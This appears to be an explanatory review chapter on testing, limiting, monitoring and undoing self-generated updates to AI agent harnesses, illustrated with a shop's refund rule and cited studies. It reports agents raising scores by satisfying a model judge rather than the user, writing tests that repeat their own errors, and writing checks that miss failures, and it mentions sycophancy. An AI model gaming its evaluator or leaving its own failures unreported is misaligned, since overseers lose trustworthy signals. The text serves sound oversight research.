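Writing a reference answer for every case takes time, and many tasks have more than one correct answer. Shi and colleagues instead used a rubric with 11 criteria, such as whether the result does what the user asked, whether the code runs, and how easy it is to read. A model inspected the code, ran it where necessary, and gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. It scored each result three times, and the researchers averaged the points.

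They compared the model with people on 56 results. The model agreed with the final human grade 93.0% of the time on whether a result was at least partly usable on a given criterion, about the same as the individual human graders (92.9%). But if nearly all results are usable, a judge can reach a similar rate of agreement without telling good results from bad. For example, two judges who each randomly call 95% of results usable will agree 90.5% of the time.

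Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the full three-point grades, the averages were much lower:

| Comparison | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Human graders with the final human grade | 0.542 |
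| Model with the final human grade | 0.173 |
| Human graders with each other | 0.341 |
| Model with the human graders | 0.144 |

The first two rows overstate how well the human graders did, because the person who set the final grade had read their grades and reasons. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and the model still does less than half as well. On robustness, its kappa with the final grade was zero, which is what a judge would get by giving every result the same grade.

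Shi and colleagues conclude that the model can partly replace human graders. It may be good enough to pick out useless results, but an owner looking for regressions also needs to detect moderate drops in quality, and the model's grades are much less reliable for that.

#### Edits that satisfy the measure

When an editor works towards a score, the score can rise without the agent improving. Chen and colleagues measured how rich the agent's answers were by their average length, which rose from 241 to 622 characters after the updates. Some of the added text may well be useful, but an instruction to pad every answer would also have raised the average.

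In another experiment, Shi and colleagues turned the model judge's criticisms into instructions for revising each result. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points across 19 combinations of model and harness. Revising without these instructions raised scores less. But the same judge graded the revisions by the same rubric, so part of the gain may come from satisfying the judge rather than the user. Even by this judge's scores, revision often made individual results worse. With Claude Code, between 19 and 34 of the 129 results scored lower than before, depending on the model.

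A model that writes a test can also repeat the mistake the test should catch. Suppose the coding agent that wrote "refund any order that arrives late" also writes the test for late-parcel tickets. It will probably check that the customer gets a refund, so all 40 wrong refunds will pass. A second model that reads only the complaint could easily write the same test. The definition of success has to come from another source, such as the refund policy or a person who applies it.

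### A reference made by experts

Jiang and colleagues had experts define success for the agent they edited, a diagnostic pipeline that reads the assistant's logs and classifies why an answer failed. The possible causes are missing documentation, a failed search, the prompt, the model, and a broken tool. The pipeline can also report that nothing failed, or that the evidence doesn't show the cause. It combines fixed rules with judgements from language models.

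The researchers sampled 150 production sessions. Three domain scientists labelled the turns (each a question and its answer), and a fourth person settled disagreements. After exclusions, 150 turns had an expert label. The researchers used 98 to develop edits and kept 52 for evaluation, with all turns from a session in the same set. Unanswered items counted as uncertain. The experts also explained their labels, which helped the researchers see what to change.

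Before testing each edit, a person named the target turns that it should correct and the control turns that it should leave alone. The researchers accepted an edit only if the targets improved and the controls stayed stable. They tested 12 edits, accepting three and rejecting nine. Agreement with the experts rose as follows:

| Version | Development turns (98) | Evaluation turns (52) | All (150) |
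|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| A model may overrule certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better checks of documents and clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules on clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

The first accepted edit let a model override the fixed rules in seven situations where the model could check the evidence itself. The edit corrected nine labelled turns without introducing errors in any others. Most of the rejected edits tried to change a model's conclusion without changing the evidence it had.

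#### Telling an edit from chance

To measure chance variation, the researchers edited the instructions without changing their meaning. The edit still changed the diagnosis of 9 of 171 turns in one run and 11 in another, and only two turns changed in both. The last two accepted edits each gained three turns overall, which is well within that variation.

Naming the target turns in advance makes small effects easier to recognize. If about 10 of 171 turns change at random, each turn has about a 6% chance of changing. Three turns named beforehand would all change by chance only about once in 5,000 tries, assuming they change independently. Without the names, three changed turns out of 171 would not be evidence of an effect, because about 10 would change by chance anyway.

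The improvement on the evaluation turns is less certain. Agreement rose from 67% to 77%, a gain of five turns. Even if no turn got worse, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16. In addition, about two thirds of the turns had a label from only one expert.

This took several experts and a careful record of every attempt. A shop could do something similar on a smaller scale by having two supervisors review 150 tickets and write down what the agent should have done and why. Their reasons would be as useful to the coding agent as any complaint.

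### Running both versions

Jiang and colleagues also tested a change to the assistant itself. It often asked a clarifying question when it already had enough information, so they edited its prompt. They took 288 questions from real traffic, saved the documents that the assistant had found for each, and ran the original prompt twice and the edited prompt once:

| | Original | Original, rerun | Edited |
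|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a clarifying question (Claude Opus 4.8) | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Should have asked but didn't (Claude Opus 4.8) | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Asked a clarifying question (GPT-5.6) | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Should have asked but didn't (GPT-5.6) | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Rerunning the unchanged assistant with Claude Opus 4.8 removed 17 questions. The edit seems to remove 44 questions when compared with the first run, but 27 when compared with the rerun. Selecting cases because they show a fault adds to this overestimate, since some showed it by chance and will improve without any edit.

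The edit also caused the assistant, in several more cases, to answer when it should have asked which system the user meant. A test that counted only unnecessary questions would have missed these errors and recorded the edit as a success. Similarly, the shop should count both the refunds it wrongly gives and the refunds it wrongly refuses.

The edited prompt also changed answers to the control questions, so the experiment can't show whether the new instruction caused the change or any rewording would have. A placebo would help separate the two. The researchers used one in a different test, where they gave the assistant a new page of documentation about AI coding tools. The share of relevant facts the assistant used rose from 7.0% to 20.2% with the new page, and was 6.0% with an unrelated page of the same length. They inserted the page directly, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant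 would have found it. Neither the edited prompt nor the new page had reached users.

### Keeping cases from the editor

The Sports Agent's developers use a system that automatically splits each batch of logs, usually one day's, into two parts. The system diagnoses failures and drafts edits from one part, and uses the other only for testing. It drafts an edit only after enough different cases point to the same fault.

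Each edit then runs alongside the current version. The system combines the edits that pass and adopts the new harness only if it beats the old one on the held-out cases by more than the normal variation in scores.

A harness that only ever gains instructions becomes long and repetitive, so the system also merges overlapping entries and retires harmful ones. Tidying up rarely raises the score, and a rule that demanded a gain would block nearly all of it. The system therefore uses a non-inferiority test, which asks only that the new version is not much worse:

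score after tidying ≥ score before tidying − ε.

By default, ε is the same allowance for chance variation. This is sensible for one change, but the allowance applies again to each later change. If ε were half a point, ten rounds of tidying could all pass and still lose nearly five points in total.

A fixed test set can reveal a slow loss like this. Chen and colleagues ran 30 successive versions on the same questions. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0 overall, but it fell several times along the way and peaked at 89.5 with version 19. They suggest that an update aimed at one kind of failure may harm other tasks. The held-out cases from a single day may not include those tasks.

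Hidden cases also become less reliable as tests when they guide many decisions, as happened with the reused questions in *VHarness-SRSI*. At Argonne, the evaluation turns were not supposed to influence the choice of edits, but Jiang and colleagues reversed one revision because agreement on those turns had fallen from 72% to 66%. One such decision does little harm, but dozens would make results on those turns unreliable.

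Splitting the logs by session keeps a conversation from appearing in both the training and test sets, but two users can still ask the same question in separate sessions. The shop should put near-identical tickets in the same set, and replace hidden tickets once the coding agent has read them.

### Choosing tests for one edit

A random sample may contain few cases that an edit could affect. If 3% of the shop's tickets concern late parcels, 100 random tickets will include about three. To address this, *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessLens, which chooses test tasks according to the behaviour an edit is meant to change.

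HarnessLens first groups the available tasks by what the user wants. Each proposed edit names the behaviour it targets and the logs that support it. An editing agent then picks the tasks that produced those logs, tasks with similar goals or tools, and other tasks where the edit might do harm. It runs the old and new harnesses on all of these tasks and compares the resulting logs as well as the scores, because an agent can pass a task without showing the intended behaviour.

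If the edit seems to help and no regression appears, a program assembles another batch. At most two tasks carry over, and the rest are previously unused, preferably from groups the first batch missed. The edit has to succeed on this second batch too.

The researchers tested HarnessLens with three harnesses on four benchmarks, with 30 tasks available for editing in each. It improved average performance on held-out tasks by 7.6% to 13.6%, depending on the harness. It was limited to 200 task runs and model sessions combined, while the three competing methods could use 300 to 4,800 task runs.

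All of these tasks came with an evaluator, so the reduction is in the number of runs, not in the work of deciding what success means. But fewer runs would save a lot of money for an owner who pays experts to judge each case.

The usefulness of the first batch depends on how well the editing agent predicts what could go wrong. Agents have been poor at this. The editor in *Agentic Harness Engineering* predicted only about one in nine regressions. The confirmation batch helps because it includes tasks the editor didn't choose. The shop could do the same by testing the refund rule on many late-parcel tickets and a random sample of all other tickets.

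### Comparing updates without labels

Even when nobody can tell whether a result is right, it may be possible to tell which of two results is worse. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin et al., 2026) uses this to check updates before an agent stores them.

In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. After one update, the agent passes the belt safely. After another, it knocks the sushi out of place. It reaches the destination in the same number of steps and with the same score both times, so no rule based only on those two numbers can distinguish the updates, whatever its threshold.

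DoppelVet searches for such a twin on purpose. Given a proposed update, it generates alternatives and keeps those that produce exactly the same signals for the existing check on a set of replayed cases. It then picks the one whose behaviour differs most visibly from that of the proposed update. It runs both updates from the same starting state, and a language model judges whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. Because the order of the pair may affect the judgement, DoppelVet presents it both ways and averages the two scores. If it finds no suitable alternative, it doesn't store the update.

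At the shop, the existing check might be that the agent now refunds the customer who complained. Both "refund any order that arrives late" and "refund late orders unless the customer gave a wrong address" pass this check. But the two rules lead to different actions on the ticket with the wrong house number, which gives a reviewer a specific difference to examine.

The researchers measured detection with AUC, the probability that a harmful update gets a higher risk score than a harmless one. A value of 0.5 means guessing. Across nine language models, these were the average results:

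| Test | Without the comparison | With DoppelVet |
|---|---|---|
| Small programs in simulated grid worlds | 0.762 | 0.940 |
| Written memories for retail and airline support | 0.681 | 0.826 |

Agents in the grid worlds also updated themselves for ten generations. The share of runs that got worse at some point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%, and none were worse at the end. The full system can also detect a violation later and restore an earlier state, so the comparison may not account for all of the improvement.

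The grid worlds are small enough for a program to list the possible updates. The customer-service test is closer to the shop's work, but in that test the system would still rank a harmful update below a harmless one about 17% of the time. Duan and colleagues also chose the thresholds for accepting an update using separate calibration cases, so an owner would probably still need some labelled examples.

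They warn that a judge's preference for one update doesn't show that the update is safe. For example, both versions of the refund rule give a refund to a customer who has already accepted a replacement. The comparison can reveal only the harms on which the two updates differ, and the judge has to know the refund policy to recognize those harms.

### What a test without regressions allows

Suppose the shop builds 60 good tests from independent tickets, runs both versions, and finds no regressions. If the update breaks a share r of all tickets, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is

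r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit on the regression rate at 95% confidence:

| Tests without a regression | Upper limit on the regression rate | Regressions in 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | up to 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | up to 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1 |

The refund rule mishandles 40 tickets in 1,000, or 4%. A random sample of 60 tickets would include none of these about 9% of the time, and the rule would then pass. Shi and colleagues give a similar warning about their check for files that the log didn't support. They found no such files in 41 restored workspaces, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of workspaces containing them extends to 8.6%.

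The formula assumes the evaluator recognizes every regression. If the evaluator catches only half, 60 clean tests are compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. The formula also assumes the tests are independent, so 33 copies of the same question count as roughly one test. Some cases would also change by chance, so the shop would have to compare the count with the count from a rerun of the old version.

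The limit applies to tickets like those in the sample. Gift orders make up 2% of the shop's tickets, so there is a 30% chance that 60 random tickets include none. The shop can deliberately add gift orders to the sample, but only because it knows they exist.

Logs also don't contain requests that users haven't made yet. During the basketball playoffs, 3.4% of the questions to Alibaba's sports agent were about player transactions. In the offseason, the share rose to 32.1%. A test set of 100 questions drawn from the playoff logs would have included about three on player transactions, which would soon make up nearly a third of the questions.

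## How can an untested update be limited, watched and undone?

The refund rule could pass 60 random test tickets by luck, and many owners can't build even 60 good tests. An owner who releases an update anyway can limit how many users it reaches, watch for signs of damage, and keep a way to restore the old version.

### Limiting how far an edit reaches

The easiest way to limit an untested update is to narrow the edit itself. The shop could first apply the refund rule only when the order cost less than $50 and the courier's record shows that the courier caused the delay. This would exclude the customer who typed the wrong house number, but a customer who had already accepted a replacement could still get a refund.

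Some limits belong in code, where the agent can't misread them. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a high task score should never make up for breaking a mandatory rule, such as a spending ceiling or a requirement for human approval. A refund tool that pays out at most $300 a day under the new rule would cap the damage however the agent interprets its instructions.

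The owner can also limit who gets the update. A canary release sends a small share of requests to the new version while the old one handles the rest. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes this as established practice in ordinary software, where teams expand a release in steps and can set it to roll back automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold.

*FastCI* (2026) describes the gradual release of a system that runs automated tests on software for training language models. The developers first tried it on a separate copy of their testing service. In production, they began by recording a small subset of tests, then sent a code change through the whole system if its title contained a keyword. They removed the keyword requirement only after recording more of the tests. A single configuration setting could return new requests to the old system or switch the new one off.

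A keyword is a good way to find crashes early, but it doesn't give a fair comparison, because people choose which changes to try it on. The owner must assign the update at random to get a fair comparison.

### What a random comparison can settle

Suppose the shop applies the new refund rule to a random 10% of customers for two weeks and keeps the old agent for everyone else. Each customer should stay in the same group, so that a follow-up message doesn't reach the other version. The two versions also need separate memories. Otherwise the old agent will soon be reading notes written under the new rule, and the update will affect the comparison group too.

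Assume the old agent refunds 5% of tickets, all correctly. The rule adds 30 correct refunds and 40 wrong ones per 1,000 tickets, which raises the share to 12%. After two weeks the shop would expect these results:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 200 | 1,800 |
| Refunds | 24 | 90 |
| Share refunded | 12% | 5% |

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. A postal strike or a new model from the provider can't explain it either, because either event would affect both groups. So the shop can conclude that the rule caused the extra refunds.

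Randomization doesn't show whether those refunds were right, so someone still has to check them against the refund policy. If the shop compared thanks or complaints instead, the group with the rule would probably look better, just as users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o. But comparing the groups' refunds shows a supervisor where to look, and reading 24 refunds would take an afternoon and reveal about eight wrong ones. The shop would have paid those eight wrong refunds in the trial, instead of 80 if it had given everyone the rule.

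This works because the rule changes something the shop can count. Two weeks of tickets are far too few to detect the one-point fall in the success rate directly, even if someone scored them all.

The result also applies only to the period of the trial. A rule that works well during a sale, for example, may work badly afterward. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when conditions are changing, they also change during the comparison, and that researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases in this setting.

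#### Keeping some customers on the old version

The shop can detect losses that build up over many updates by keeping a small group of customers on the original version. To detect a fall from 80% to 79% after one update, it would need about 25,600 scored tickets per version. If ten such updates lowered the rate to 70%, it would need only about 290 per version to detect the difference from the original.

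Lonkar builds the same idea into a set of rules for adopting updates. A new version must beat the current one on at least one main goal, but the system compares its other abilities with those of a fixed older version, so small losses can't build up unnoticed over several updates. When the owner replaces the fixed version, a separate test limits how much ability the replacement may lose, but these permitted losses add up with each replacement. Lonkar supports the rules with proofs and a simulation but doesn't test them on a real agent.

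A comparison group has costs, too. Its customers go without every improvement, and the provider may retire the model that the old version uses.

### Checks that miss the failures they should report

A supervisor can read 24 refunds but can't watch every ticket indefinitely. Instead, the coding agent could write automatic checks along with its update. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested how well agents write such checks.

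In the experiments, coding agents wrote programs that carry out a task without calling a model at each step. The agents improved these programs over repeated runs, then left them to run on their own. The tasks came from five domains: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, a simulated service that needs more or fewer computers as demand changes, and a daily report compiled from the apps in AppWorld. OpenAI's Codex wrote the programs for the main results, and parts of the study were repeated with up to six other models.

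For some of the programs, the agent had to write down each rule's assumptions and include checks that tested them as the program ran. Cao and colleagues then changed the environment, for example by altering what an action did or how an app responded. Separate model sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of these changes. A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance, and a check counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs.

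The table shows the share of failures that Codex's checks and two alternatives missed. The outcome rule raises an alarm when a program's success count falls below half its normal average. The general monitor learns the usual range of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when they leave that range.

| Domain | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
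|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Service scaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In one Seaquest program, a submarine had to pick up divers, and a check tested whether touching a diver added one to the number on board. After the environment changed, the divers swam away and the submarine never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to zero with no alarm.

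The checks were usually correct but covered too little. Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the checks without changing the Seaquest programs, and the share of missed failures fell from 52% to 4%.

Codex could usually repair the failures once someone called it, even without being told what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, all 37 in service scaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. Two of the weaker models could rarely repair their service-scaling programs, so an alarm would have helped them much less.

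The miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. When the researchers pooled all programs written under the standard instructions, the 95% intervals for the miss rate went as low as 40% in Seaquest, 44% in service scaling and 8% in Kangaroo. The AppWorld result is firmer because the researchers repeated the test with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. They had chosen the definition of failure after seeing early results, but they fixed it before the repeat.

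#### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions didn't mention that the program would run unattended. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could call the agent back for repairs. With this paragraph, the checks in Codex's new programs missed 6% of Seaquest failures, down from 69%, and none of the AppWorld failures, down from 95%. The researchers had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and 50% in AppWorld.

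In Seaquest, all 16 of these programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the standard programs did. Without those checks, these programs would have missed 70%. The checks also raised a few more false alarms, in 10% of unchanged runs instead of 6%. An AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct, so Codex compared different ways of getting the same information, such as a filtered list and the full list.

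The same paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld, which still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures. Asking for wide coverage didn't work either. When the researchers told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every Seaquest failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

#### What a timely alarm is worth

The researchers then used recorded runs to reconstruct ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before day 4. An alarm could trigger one repair session. A value of 1 means that the program achieved as much as it would have without the change:

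| What called the agent | Seaquest | Service scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor that Codex wrote on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer but keeping the programs' own checks would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service scaling. In AppWorld, the standard checks gave a value of 0.36, barely better than the 0.33 without any call, while the checks Codex wrote after reading the extra paragraph gave 0.90.

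Part of the Seaquest gap comes from allowing only one repair, because some checks triggered it on a false alarm before anything had changed. If early false alarms had not used up the repair, the programs' own checks would have reached 0.60, still well below the general monitor.

A serious drawback of the general monitor is that it also responds to harmless changes. In the first four domains of the earlier table, it raised an alarm in 40% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

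#### What applies to updates

These programs failed because their environment changed. An update changes the agent instead, so the study doesn't show how many regressions a coding agent's checks would miss. Codex could also run its program in the changed environment while repairing it, whereas the shop can't repeat the same interactions with its customers.

The reason for the misses probably does carry over. Like the tests of the shop's refund tool, a check written along with the refund rule may cover only the payment and fail to check whether the customer was owed the money.

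AppWorld is the closest match to the shop, since neither the program nor the agent can see whether the result is right. The shop could compare each refund with records the agent might not have opened, as Codex did in AppWorld. A short program could look up the courier's record and any replacement order, and raise an alarm if either conflicts with the refund. It would miss refunds to customers who had only asked where their parcel was. A paragraph would also be enough to explain to the coding agent what its checks are for, although the results with open models suggest that whether this helps depends on the model.

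A monitor based on normal records is harder to use after an update. The refund rule is supposed to increase refunds, so an alarm about more refunds would go off whether the rule is good or bad. The alarm is a reason to read some tickets, but it doesn't prove there is a regression.

### Going back to the old version

If the tickets show a regression and the shop kept the previous version of the rule, it can restore that version without having to repair the new one immediately.

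*Agentic Harness Engineering* stores each part of the harness in a separate file and saves every logical edit as its own entry in a version history. The system can then show what an edit changed and reverse it without changing the rest. An owner should also record which harness version and model handled each ticket, so that people can tell which customers an update affected.

Reversing an edit is simplest if nothing else has changed since. The shop added its refund rule, then a rule asking for photos, then an exception for missing parcels. If it removes only the refund rule, it is left with a combination of rules it has never run. If it goes back to the version before the refund rule, it also loses every unrelated improvement made since. Releasing one change at a time, and waiting for the result before starting the next, avoids this choice.

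#### Memories written under the update

Restoring an old instruction file may not restore the agent's old behavior. Suppose the refund rule is in force for a month, during which the agent writes notes such as "customers with late parcels are satisfied once they get a refund". After the shop deletes the rule, the agent still reads those notes and may keep refunding people who aren't owed anything.

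The shop could restore its whole memory from before the update, but it would lose a month of valid lessons. It could instead delete only the entries that came from affected tickets. To do that, it would need a link from each entry to its evidence, like the links WikiTrace keeps, and a record of which harness version produced each log.

Deleting or correcting a record often leaves behind the summaries and skills derived from it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks. The survey describes one method that withdraws everything derived from a faulty record and restores only what it can validate. This works only if the system has recorded which entries came from which, and an agent that merges old notes into a general lesson often discards that information.

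#### Actions that remain

Lonkar states that restoring a configuration doesn't reverse what the agent did outside it, so undoing the update wouldn't recover refunds the agent had already issued. The shop could ask 40 customers to return the money, but losing their goodwill might be worse for the shop than losing the money.

Restoring an agent halfway through a task can add to the damage. Ding and colleagues describe how a restarted agent may word a request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving system treats it as new. At the shop, this could mean a second refund for the same parcel. The shop can prevent this by recording every completed payment and giving the restarted agent the recorded result instead of letting it call the payment tool again.

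Delaying an action is easier than reversing it. During the trial, the shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, which would give a supervisor time to cancel the wrong ones.

Research offers little help with any of this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 provided any way to undo a change. They found none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Some of the 27 can restore only their own records, so even fewer address actions such as payments. The collection isn't exhaustive, but the imbalance is too large for a few missing papers to explain.

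### A written contract for each edit

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, propose treating a harness edit like a code change to a system where safety is critical. Each edit would come with a change contract that answers six questions. For the refund rule, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer for the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Which component changes? | The agent's instructions |
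| Which failure does it target? | The agent apologizes to customers who are owed a refund |
| What improvement does it predict? | More of these customers get their refund |
| What must stay the same? | No refund for customers who gave a wrong address or accepted a replacement |
| What could prove it wrong? | A supervisor reads every refund in a two-week trial |
| How can someone undo it? | Remove the rule, cancel refunds on hold, and review the memories written during the trial |

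Filling in the fourth row could have prevented the problem, because whoever fills it in has to name the customers who should not get a refund. But a coding agent that has read only the complaint might leave the row empty.

Fu and colleagues also want a person to approve any edit that affects permissions, credentials or human review. Their survey lists canary releases and reliable ways to undo harness edits as work still to be done. It includes no experiment showing that contracts reduce regressions.

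The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, where edits come with similar written predictions. Over ten rounds, the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The final harness was the one that scored best of the ten on those same tasks, so luck probably contributed to the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used for the editing, the agent's success rate was 75.6% with the final harness and 75.2% with the original.

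The experiment had no version without written predictions, so it can't show how much the predictions helped. The editor also missed most regressions, and only 11.8% of the tasks it listed as at risk regressed. The system used benchmark scores to decide which edits to undo, whereas the shop would depend on its supervisor reading refunds.

Canary releases have long been used in ordinary software, where a crash or a slow page is easy to measure. None of these works measures how many harmful agent updates a gradual release would have stopped.

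### The cost of slower improvement

Caution delays good updates as well as bad ones. During the two-week trial, about 54 customers who were owed a refund would not get one because they were in the comparison group. The trial would also prevent about 72 wrong refunds, but the shop wouldn't know that beforehand. If the rule had been a good one, the delay would have denied those 54 customers their refunds without preventing any wrong ones.

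At two weeks per update, the shop could make at most 26 updates a year. It could run several trials at once by assigning customers to each one separately, but then some customers would get combinations of updates that might conflict. A busier company would need less time for each trial.

The shop can release some edits faster than others. A correction to its opening hours can go to everyone at once, because anyone can check the new text and a mistake does little harm. An edit that lets the agent pay out money, close an account or write to memory should go out more slowly, because restoring the old file would leave much of the damage in place.
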